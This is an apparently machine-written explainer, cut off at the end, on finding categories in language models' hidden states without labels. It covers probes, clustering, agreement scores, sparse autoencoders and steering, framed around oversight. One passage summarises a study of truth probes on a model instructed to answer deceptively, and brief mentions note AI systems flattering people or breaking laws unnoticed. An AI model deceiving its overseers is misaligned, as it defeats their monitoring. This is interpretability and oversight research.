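# Finding categories in an AI model's internal states without labels

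## What it means to find categories without labels

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make its prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information about the text's topic, grammar and tone, and perhaps about whether a statement in it is true. Finding categories without labels means sorting these lists into groups without telling the sorting method what the groups are. In the more common approach, people label examples as true or false, or as safe or malicious, and a method learns to tell the two sets apart.

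A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token from the vectors of the layer below. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It typically has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Questions about categories are then partly questions about where these points lie.

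Researchers were studying the internal states of neural networks long before today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jeffrey Elman in 1991 traced the path of a simple network's hidden states as it processed a sentence word by word. Later researchers inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nobody had trained the networks to do this. Researchers who use label-free methods hope that a model already contains structure like this, which people can interpret.

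The standard tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic recipe, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. A linear probe computes

$$p(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With labels, training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Without labels, training needs some other target, and label-free probes differ mainly in what they put in its place.

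A probe normally reads a single layer, so someone has to choose one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained probes on every layer of their models. Probes on middle layers tended to carry over to new situations better than probes on late layers, and early layers gave little signal. The researchers' rule is to use the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance.

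### Why an overseer might distrust labels

Labels contain the mistakes of the people who wrote them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models imitated human errors or produced false claims that human raters scored highly. They expect these problems to get worse as models take on complex work, where human feedback is less reliable.

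For some questions there is no correct label to collect. An annotator can check whether cats are mammals, but can't look up whether a model represents that sentence as true or only as something people tend to write. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that researchers can write down what they believe to be true, but have no reference answers for what the model itself knows. Progress on this problem is also hard to measure, because there is no answer key in fields where human experts struggle. Mallen and colleagues got round this by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They knew the right answers, so they could test whether a probe recovered them while the model's output was wrong.

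Labels also cover only the behaviours that someone thought of. A team that labels examples of flattery may get a good flattery detector, but it has no reason to expect that detector to catch a kind of misconduct nobody has described yet. Canavan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice.

In that case, though, the overseer cannot check the label-free method either. Working without labels avoids errors in the labels, but it also removes the most direct way to notice other errors. Canavan and colleagues warn that the method's inadequacy may stay hidden until it fails catastrophically.

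### Groups and directions

Label-free methods return either a partition or a direction, and the two are easy to confuse. A partition divides items into groups so that each item is in exactly one. Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, write it as a function that gives each of $n$ items a group number from 1 to $k$ and uses every number. A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which the states vary, and it gives each state a position on a scale.

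Farquhar and colleagues tried both on the same data, which they built from contrast pairs (two inputs that differ only in the answer given). Their k-means method looked for two centres and assigned each item to the nearer one, which yields a partition. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the items vary most, and the researchers turned that direction into a classifier by cutting it at zero. The two methods performed similarly in all their experiments. There is a simple reason why they can. A state $h$ lies nearer to centre $c_1$ than to centre $c_2$ exactly when

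$$(c_1-c_2)\cdot h>\tfrac12\left(\|c_1\|^2-\|c_2\|^2\right)$$

so a two-group k-means partition is also a linear probe, with weights $c_1-c_2$.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. Suppose the hidden states for film reviews vary smoothly from hostile to glowing. Cutting that range at zero would produce two groups, even though the states don't form separate groups. Conversely, seven groups may not line up along any single direction. An overseer who hears that a model "has a category" for something should ask whether there is a gap between the states or whether they vary continuously.

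The groups and directions also come without names. Group numbers are arbitrary, and a label-free method doesn't determine which end of a direction corresponds to truth. Mallen and colleagues use labelled examples to decide, reversing the probe's sign if it ranks true statements above false ones less than half the time. This can help substantially. They cite Fabien Roger's finding that some probes with random weights separate true from false well once someone has fixed the sign. Choosing the layer also uses labels, since computing a margin over chance requires known answers. "Without labels" therefore describes how a method learns its groups or direction, but often not the whole procedure.

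### Four questions to ask of a category

Once a method has returned a category, we can test whether the category is separate from the others, whether it recurs when the method is rerun, whether it means something, and whether the model uses it. A category can pass any one of these tests and fail the other three.

Separation is the easiest to measure, and the usual score is the silhouette. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group. Compute its average distance to the members of each other group as well, and let $b_i$ be the smallest of these averages. Then

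$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the silhouette of the partition is the mean of $s_i$ over all items. It runs from -1 to 1. A value near 1 means that items lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, and a negative value means the reverse.

A good score of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. Gagolewski and colleagues took 52 measures of cluster quality, including the silhouette, and searched a large set of benchmark datasets for the partitions that maximised each one. Many of the measures favoured partitions that matched expert groupings poorly. A dataset can also have more than one expert grouping, and one of the benchmark datasets has six reference partitions.

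Recurrence matters because many methods start from random numbers. The number that fixes the starting point is the seed, and a category that disappears under a new seed is a poor basis for oversight. Checking this means comparing two partitions, $U$ and $V$, of the same $N$ items. Let $k_{11}$ be the number of pairs of items that both partitions put together, and $k_{00}$ the number that both keep apart. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, and the adjusted Rand index corrects it for chance:

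$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{k_{11}+k_{00}}{\binom{N}{2}},\qquad \mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

Here $E[\mathrm{RI}]$ is the average score of random partitions. The usual calculation keeps the group sizes fixed and shuffles the items among them. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes alternatives with their own expected values, such as drawing from all partitions with the same number of groups. The adjusted score therefore depends on how the random partitions are drawn, and this choice can greatly change how partitions rank. Identical partitions score 1 and random ones average 0. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) notes that the score can also be negative.

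A second family of agreement scores measures how much knowing an item's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other. The entropy of a partition with group sizes $n_1,\dots,n_k$ is $H=-\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\ln\frac{n_j}{N}$. Write $H(U,V)$ for the entropy of the finer partition formed by all the overlaps between groups of $U$ and groups of $V$, and $\bar H$ for the average of $H(U)$ and $H(V)$. Then mutual information, its normalised form and its adjusted form are

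$$\mathrm{MI}=H(U)+H(V)-H(U,V),\quad \mathrm{NMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}}{\bar H},\quad \mathrm{AMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}-E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\bar H-E[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) consider normalised mutual information unsuitable for comparing partitions because random partitions do not consistently score 0 on it. They recommend the adjusted Rand index when the reference partition has large groups of equal size, and adjusted mutual information when it is unbalanced and contains small groups. An overseer looking for rare failures among mostly ordinary behaviour usually has an unbalanced reference partition.

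It is harder to establish what a group means, because meaning depends on content and geometry alone cannot supply it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe that predicts grammatical category with high accuracy may rely mainly on word identity, since particular words go with particular categories. So even with labels, researchers can misidentify what a probe has detected. Label-free methods are at least as prone to this mistake, because someone has to look at a finished group and decide what to call it.

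Even a correctly named category may have no effect on what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a model's final-layer hidden states from trials the model got wrong. The probe recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate, so the states contained information that the model did not act on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and tested which internal states matter by patching, which means swapping in states from another input. Patching some middle-layer states changed the model's count even though probes could read little count information from them. Probes could read the count from the final-layer states for the objects, but patching those states did not affect the prediction.

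In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a truth probe detects and what affects the model's answers. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then split its hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 on each list had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

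When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the order of these results held but the gap shrank, with figures of 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The experiment supports the conclusion that nobody can tell from the probe's weights alone which features the model relies on, and that finding out takes an intervention. It doesn't show that the probe-only features do nothing.

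### A worked example

Four hidden states, reduced to two dimensions, can show why choosing a partition is a problem in its own right. Suppose they lie at (3,1), (3,-1), (-3,1) and (-3,-1). The first axis is topic, with sport on the right and cookery on the left. The second is truth, with true statements above and false ones below.

A natural rule is to choose the split with the smallest total squared distance from the states to their group centres. Splitting by topic puts the centres at (3,0) and (-3,0). Every state is 1 away from its centre, so the total is 4. Splitting by truth puts the centres at (0,1) and (0,-1). Every state is 3 away from its centre, so the total is 36. The topic split has the lowest total of the seven possible splits of four states into two groups.

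The silhouette is also higher for the topic split. Under that split, each state is at distance 2 from the other state in its group, and at distances 6 and $\sqrt{40}\approx6.32$ from the two states in the other group. So $a=2$ and $b\approx6.16$, which gives a silhouette of about 0.68. Under the truth split, $a=6$ and $b\approx4.16$, and the silhouette is about -0.31.

Stretching the truth axis by a factor of four moves the states to (3,4), (3,-4), (-3,4) and (-3,-4) without changing any statement's topic or truth value. The topic split now leaves a total of 64 and the truth split still leaves 36, so the truth split is now the better one.

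| Scale of the axes | Squared distance, topic split | Squared distance, truth split | Silhouette, topic split | Silhouette, truth split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 36 | 0.68 | -0.31 |
| Truth axis stretched fourfold | 64 | 36 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Each axis divided by its own spread | 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A common remedy is to divide each axis by its standard deviation so that no axis counts more than another. Here that produces an exact tie, as the last row shows.

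The two partitions are also about as different as they could be. Of the six pairs of states, both partitions separate the two diagonal pairs, and they disagree about the other four, so the Rand index is 1/3. Two random even splits of four items are identical one time in three and cross the other two times, which gives an expected Rand index of 5/9. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for this expected value, is therefore -0.5. The normalised score is not corrected for chance. Identical splits score 1 and crossed splits score 0, so random even splits average 1/3 rather than 0.

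Rerunning a method does not help to choose between the partitions. A method that returned the topic split under every seed would have a perfect agreement score, but an overseer who wanted to catch false statements would still have the wrong categories. The data alone do not determine which partition is wanted. The preference for topic came from the relative lengths of the axes, and the names "topic" and "truth" are not in the four points.

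Farquhar and colleagues found something close to this arrangement in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked it to classify texts by topic, using a prompt that described a character, Alice, who always answers wrongly when the text is about a company. The contrast-pair data formed four distinct clusters when plotted along their three main directions of variation. One could divide the clusters by the correct topic or by Alice's opinion, and label-free methods tend to pick whichever is more prominent.

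## Grouping hidden states by distance

In the four-state example, stretching one axis changed which split was better. Real hidden states have thousands of axes, and before running a clustering algorithm, researchers make several more choices that affect which states count as close.

Three recent studies made these choices differently. One applied k-means repeatedly to the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to see what kinds of token it would find. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) grouped tokens in four models to explain how the models classify texts. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, steer an agent through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The study grouped the sentences the model wrote while deciding where to move.

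### Preparing the states

The three studies used hidden states from different layers. Yu and colleagues used the last layer because earlier work had found that it tends to hold the information most relevant to the task. The Qwen study used layer 20, and Okcu and colleagues used layer 15.

The groups also depend on which tokens are included. A single token's state carries a lot of information about the token itself and what may follow it, so groups of single-token states often correspond to kinds of word. The Qwen study left out the first token of each document, whose state in many models is a far longer vector than the others and would distort the averages. Yu and colleagues dropped tokens that occurred fewer than five times and kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining one. The sampling stops very common words from taking up most of the groups, but dropping rare tokens may remove the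 ones an overseer is looking for.

Okcu and colleagues wanted groups of sentences, so they averaged the states of all the tokens in each sentence, a form of pooling. Averaging weakens anything that shows up in only a few tokens. If one token in a sentence of 20 has an unusual state, the average shifts by only a twentieth of that token's deviation.

The next step is usually to centre the states by subtracting their mean, and then to scale each one to length 1. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 at an angle $\theta$,

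$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos\theta$$

so after scaling, distance depends only on direction. Centring first can make a large difference. The states (10,1) and (10,-1) point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10,0), leaves (0,1) and (0,-1), which point in opposite directions.

Many researchers also reduce the number of dimensions, because distances in thousands of dimensions are slow to compute and often noisy. Okcu and colleagues used principal component analysis to go from 2,880 dimensions to 100, which kept 77.84% of the variance. This method discards the directions that vary least, which aren't necessarily noise. In the four-state example at its original scale, keeping only the first principal component would preserve 90% of the variance but erase the difference between true and false statements.

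| Model | Layer | Each vector represents | Preparation | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 | one token | centring, scaling to length 1 | 64, then 2,048 |
| BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-3B | last | one token | no rare tokens, 20 occurrences of each other token | 400 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | one sentence | averaging, 100 principal components, scaling to length 1 | 12 |

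### K-means

K-means looks for $k$ centres that lie close to the states. It tries to minimise the total squared distance

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_i-\mu_{c(i)}\|^2$$

where $c(i)$ is the group of state $h_i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$. The algorithm starts from $k$ centres, often randomly chosen states. It assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase $J$ and the number of possible partitions is finite, so the algorithm always stops.

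K-means may stop at a partition that is not the best one. In the worked example, suppose it starts from the two sport states, (3,1) and (3,-1). The cookery state (-3,1) is nearer to (3,1), and the other cookery state, (-3,-1), is nearer to (3,-1), so the centres move to (0,1) and (0,-1) and stay there. This is the truth split, with $J=36$, although the topic split has $J=4$. Two of the six possible pairs of starting states lead to this result. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest $J$, which here would be the topic split.

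Each pass takes time proportional to the numbers of states, centres and dimensions, so k-means can handle millions of states. Its weaknesses come from the objective. The best achievable $J$ never rises when $k$ increases, so a researcher cannot find the number of groups by minimising $J$. K-means also puts every state in some group, including states halfway between two centres. And because $J$ is a sum over states, cutting a large, spread-out group in two can lower it more than separating a small, distinct one, which is a problem for an overseer looking for rare behaviour.

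The study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried to get both broad and narrow groups by applying k-means recursively. The researcher took 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, dropped those shorter than 512 tokens and cut the rest to that length. This gave nearly 25 million hidden states. The researcher used k-means to divide a random sample of one million states into 64 groups, then ran it within each group to split that group in two. Five rounds of splitting gave $64\times2^5=2{,}048$ groups, and the researcher then assigned all the hidden states to these groups by distance.

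Some of the first 64 groups looked like familiar categories, such as adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun group split into physical things and social or abstract things, and the next round divided these into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. The word "in" appeared in several groups, depending on its context. One group held "in" after a verb, another held it in medical text, and another held it at the start of a sentence. The researcher also searched for sequences of tokens from chosen groups. A search for "was" or "were", then a verb similar to "inaugurate", then "in" returned passages that fitted the pattern.

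Some splits were not meaningful. When the verb group divided, "is", "was", "are" and "be" ended up on both sides. A recursive method splits a group in two whether or not it contains two kinds of thing, and later rounds cannot reunite states that an earlier round separated.

The researcher also tested whether a group's centre could affect the model's output. In one case, the prompt ended in "import java", and the researcher replaced the last token's state with one pointing towards the centre of a group made up mostly of "org" in Java package names. The model then wrote an "org" package instead of a "java" one. In the other reported case, the centre of a group of sentence-final full stops made the model start a new sentence mid-sentence. These two cases show that some centres lie in directions that affect the model's output, but without a success rate over many groups, they don't show how common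 this is.

### Hierarchical and density-based clustering

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with each state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a given height gives a partition, so one run provides every number of groups. In 1990, Elman used hierarchical clustering on a small network he had trained to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The nouns split into animate and inanimate things, and the verbs split by whether they needed a direct object.

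The algorithm needs a rule for the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, which can join two groups through a thin chain of intermediate states. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair and favours compact groups. Ward's rule merges the groups $A$ and $B$ that add least to the k-means objective, and the amount added is

$$\Delta J=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

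where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes. Whichever rule is in use, the algorithm cannot undo a bad merge.

The main obstacle to grouping hidden states by distance is the memory and time required. Standard implementations compare all pairs of states, and 200,000 states have about 20 billion pairs. Storing a four-byte distance for each pair takes about 80 gigabytes. Yu and colleagues measured peak memory use of 229 gigabytes for hierarchical clustering at that size, and larger runs failed. Clustering 100,000 states took about three and a half hours.

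Density-based methods look for regions where states are crowded together. HDBSCAN, a widely used one, first finds each state's core distance $\kappa$, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. It then measures the separation of two states as

$$d_m(a,b)=\max\{\kappa(a),\,\kappa(b),\,\|a-b\|\}$$

so that a state in a sparse region is far from everything. Suppose we link all pairs whose separation is below some threshold and gradually lower it. Large linked groups break into smaller ones and stray states drop out. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of thresholds and calls the remaining states noise. It needs no preset number of groups, and the groups can have irregular shapes. The user still has to choose $m$ and a minimum group size.

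When Okcu and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on their sentence vectors, it labelled 77.1% of them as noise. One explanation is that most of the sentences vary continuously rather than forming separate groups. Another is that density is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions, where the nearest and farthest neighbours can be at similar distances. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it might change with other settings. The researchers did find that the groups HDBSCAN kept were better separated locally.

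For their main analysis they chose k-means with 12 groups because it assigns every sentence to a group. It also had the highest Calinski–Harabasz score among the methods that do this. The score compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. For a fixed number of groups, it rises exactly when $J$, which k-means minimizes, falls, so k-means had an advantage. The choice is reasonable for counting how often each kind of sentence occurs, but the 12 groups include many sentences that HDBSCAN did not assign to any group.

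### Learned codebooks

A codebook is a list of learned vectors, and a method that uses one gives each state the number of the nearest vector. That much is the same as k-means. Yu and colleagues add an encoder, a small network that transforms each state before the lookup, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the original state from the chosen codebook vector. If $z_i$ is the encoded state, $e_{c(i)}$ the nearest codebook vector and $\hat h_i$ the rebuilt state, then training the encoder and decoder minimises

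$$\|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2+0.25\,\|z_i-e_{c(i)}\|^2$$

summed over states. The rebuilding error rewards codes that preserve information about the original state, and the added penalty keeps encoded states close to their codes. After each batch of data, every codebook vector in use moves slightly towards the average of the encoded states assigned to it. This is a gradual version of the k-means update. The important difference is that the encoder can change which states are close to each other.

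The codebook method grouped 500,000 states from Qwen2.5-3B in about nine minutes using 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while k-means needed seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. K-means can use less memory, though, because one version also works through the data in small batches. Okcu and colleagues used that version.

To compare the quality of the groups, Yu and colleagues ran the codebook, k-means and hierarchical clustering in 12 settings, which combined four models with three datasets of film reviews, toxic comments and news articles. They took the state from which the model makes its classification, found its group, and removed the direction of the group's average vector $v$:

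$$h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

If the group captures something the classification depends on, the model's confidence should change. The codebook produced the largest change in seven settings, k-means in five and hierarchical clustering in none. In two of the codebook's seven settings, its lead was only 0.001, which is less than its variation between seeds. Its clearest lead was on toxic comments with Llama, where the change was 0.123, against 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means. A large change can also come from what all the states have in common, which a group's average includes unless the states have been centred. Removing that shared part could disturb almost any prediction.

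Three language models also judged how well each method's groups explained the predictions, using 50 examples per setting. They ranked the codebook best in eight of the 12 settings. They never ranked it best for Llama, although it had produced the largest confidence change there on all three datasets. A group can therefore capture a direction that affects the model's predictions and still be a poor explanation for a reader.

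Some codes in a codebook can go unused, because the update never moves a vector that isn't the nearest one to any state. Yu and colleagues replace any code that has gone unused for 100 training steps with an encoded state that the current codebook fits badly. Without this replacement, the confidence change for RoBERTa on news articles fell from 0.729 to 0.714. Starting vectors chosen to be far apart did better than random ones in three of four comparisons. The exception was Qwen on news articles, where random vectors scored 0.226 and the far-apart ones 0.195. The number of groups must also be set in advance. The researchers used 400, which did slightly better than 200 or 800 in the one setting where they compared all three.

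### Naming the groups

The name that people give a group can depend on which of its members they see. The Qwen study ranked examples by closeness to the group's centre, which shows the most typical members and hides those near the boundary. A language model could usually distinguish these top examples from a mixed set, but that doesn't show whether the name fits the rest of the group. Yu and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words before displaying a group's tokens, so a group that mainly tracked commas would show only its other words.

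Okcu and colleagues were more cautious and referred to their groups by number. They had separate annotations of each sentence's function, such as reading the grid, working out a move, checking or concluding. Across 20,366 sentences, the normalised mutual information between the 12 groups and the annotations was 0.131. This match is weak, though chance explains almost none of it, since 12 random groups would score below 0.001 on so many sentences. Having more groups than categories accounts for only part of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, because twelve equal groups that each fell entirely within one of four equal categories would still score about 0.72.

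Some of the disagreement may come from the annotations, which gpt-oss-20b itself produced. When the researchers checked them against 152 sentences they had labelled by hand, 91% of the "concluding" labels were right, but only 32% of the "checking" labels were. The hidden states may also be organised around something other than the annotators' categories, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using a low agreement score.

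Groups without good names can still carry information. The researchers repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning and made it choose a move, to find the point after which its choice no longer changed. Group 10 accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% at matched positions in the same decisions. Four groups were more common than expected where the model switched moves, both from a good move to a bad one and from a bad move to a good one. An overseer could perhaps use these groups to notice that an agent is changing its choice, but not to tell whether the change is a mistake.

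### Clustering other internal quantities

Two hidden states can be close together even though the model uses them differently. Some researchers therefore cluster quantities that describe how a model produces an output. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and described every answer in two ways. One vector represented its meaning. The other held attributions, which are estimates of how much each internal feature contributed to the answer. For a feature with activation $f_j$ and an output token $y$, the attribution is

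$$A_{j\to y}=f_j\,\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial f_j}$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's score for $y$ relative to its average score for all tokens. The researchers averaged this over the tokens of the answer.

Their algorithm then looks for a partition that is simple and also keeps answers close to their group centres in both descriptions. It minimises

$$H+\beta\left[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{attribution}}\right]$$

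where $H$ is the entropy of the partition and each $D$ is an average distance from the group centres, with more probable answers counting for more. The algorithm starts with one group. It splits a group when the reduction in distance is worth the extra entropy, and removes a group when the reverse is true. Nobody has to fix the number of groups, but $\beta$ largely determines it. For a question about who sang a particular song, setting $\beta$ to 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 gave three, five and nine groups.

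A partition can easily miss the distinctions a reader would expect, as the three-group result for that question shows. The groups differed in style: solo artists with the song title in bold, bands with a longer description, and plain answers with little formatting. The artists' names varied widely within each group, so an overseer who wanted to sort the answers by the claim they made would need another method.

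Cho and colleagues report that their method achieved a lower combined distance than k-means on either description alone in 94% of comparisons. This is unsurprising, because their method optimises the combined distance and each k-means run used only one description. Their steering test is more informative. They took a representative answer from each group, weakened or strengthened the features with the largest attributions, and measured whether the model's scores for the group's answers moved accordingly. The rank correlation between intervention strength and change in score was 0.20 to 0.35, compared with -0.13 to 0.05 for groups based on meaning alone and 0.10 to 0.22 when they used a randomly chosen answer from the joint groups. The effect is modest but appeared in every configuration they tried, so attributions seem to add something that meaning leaves out.

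Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to a small change in the training data. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the model's weights. For each part $C$, here an attention head, and each token $y$ in context $x$, they computed

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right]$$

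$\phi_C$ measures how altering only that part changes the model's overall loss, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and $L$ is the average loss. Putting the values for all the heads together gives one vector per token. The researchers argue that two tokens should have similar vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, provided the model has learned the pattern involved.

They applied this to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. After standardising the values for each head, they subtracted each vector's mean, because otherwise a response common to all tokens would dominate the distances. They linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for sets of vectors with many links to each other and few to vectors outside the set. Their algorithm starts from a random vector, explores the vectors around it, and rejects a set that has fewer than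 20 members or includes nearly every vector it explored. Like HDBSCAN, it can leave vectors ungrouped, and it discards much of the dense central mass.

The search found 510 groups. Some separated different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics. Others combined different tokens, such as the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. About half (259) matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into this rate, because several autoencoder features can be active on one token but their method puts a token in at most one group.

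The runs to compute susceptibilities took up to five days on 16 to 40 high-end GPUs, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. The groups from Pythia-14M remained better connected than random sets in all the larger models, which suggests that they reflect patterns those models also learned. Running the search again on the larger models gave fewer groups, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues think this may be because sampling the weights is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, or because larger models respond to more patterns at once, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

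## Categories from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state as a sum of several vectors, each of which can define its own category. A token's hidden state can therefore belong to several categories, such as verbs, medical text and the starts of false claims, whereas a partition puts it in only one group.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If only a few features are present in any one state, a sparse autoencoder might recover them by learning a long list of directions and using only a few to describe each state.

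### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes a hidden state $h$ and computes one number for each entry in a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than $h$ has dimensions:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works like a linear probe trained without labels. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero, and the entries whose numbers stay above zero are active. The decoder adds up the active entries to rebuild the state:

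$$\hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the vector for entry $j$, normally of length 1. In the original version, training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second keeps activity low. Without some constraint like the second term, the spare entries would allow countless exact solutions, and nothing would favour the ones people can interpret.

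*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to enforce sparsity. The original version uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with the penalty above. TopK needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. Some researchers also add a contrastive term to the loss, which makes this variant one of the contrastive objectives discussed later.

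### From entries to categories

The category for entry $j$ is the set of states on which the entry is active, $\{h: z_j(h)>0\}$. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 entries and let 64 be active on each token. Each token was therefore in up to 64 categories, and the average category held at most 0.39% of the tokens. The silhouette and the adjusted Rand index don't apply to these overlapping categories, because both are defined for partitions. Because the cut-off is at zero, a state that barely activates an entry also counts as a member just like one that activates it strongly.

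Because the categories can overlap, an overseer can split the four states from the worked example, (3,1), (3,-1), (-3,1) and (-3,-1), by both topic and truth instead of having to choose one. One possible dictionary has the entries (1,0) for sport, (-1,0) for cookery, (0,1) for true and (0,-1) for false. With these entries, the state (3,1) is 3 times sport plus 1 times true, so it is in the sport category with (3,-1) and in the true category with (-3,1).

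A different dictionary scores better on the training objective. Its four entries point straight at the four states, so it also rebuilds every state exactly, but with one active entry instead of two. Its activations sum to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ per state, compared with 4 for the first dictionary, so its penalty is smaller. Its categories, such as "true and about sport" and "false and about sport", don't overlap, and none of them contains all the true statements.

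*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Finding reasoning behaviours

RISE is a method for finding categories in the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, answer 500 random training questions from the MATH dataset. They split each answer into sentence-level steps at a delimiter token and used that token's hidden state to represent the step. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2,048 entries on these states from a single layer. They kept the dictionary small because they expected reasoning behaviours to vary much less than language as a whole.

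The researchers trained the dictionary without labels but used labels to find the behaviours in it. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (checking earlier reasoning), backtracking (switching to another approach) and everything else. The researchers then identified the entries that were most active on each class of steps. On a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, the entries for reflection and backtracking lay in fairly compact regions, while those for other steps were scattered. Silhouette scores showed only a modest separation between reflection and backtracking, and a much larger one between either of them and the rest.

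To test whether the entries affect the model, the researchers discarded those that were strongly active on more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection entries into one vector $w$. They then changed the state's component along $w$ at the last token of each step. On the competition problems in AIME25, the model normally produced 90.5 reflection steps. Removing the component reduced this to 73.6, and doubling it raised the count to 131.0. (The paper's general formula and its list of results have opposite signs, but its worked example makes the direction clear.) The same vectors also worked on science questions from GPQA-Diamond and logic questions from KnowLogic, although the autoencoder was trained only on mathematics.

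| Questions | Behaviour | Normal | Component strengthened | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | reflection | 53.23 | 62.77 | 45.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond | backtracking | 11.83 | 20.31 | 6.47 |
| KnowLogic | reflection | 35.56 | 51.00 | 25.99 |
| KnowLogic | backtracking | 5.42 | 9.38 | 2.33 |

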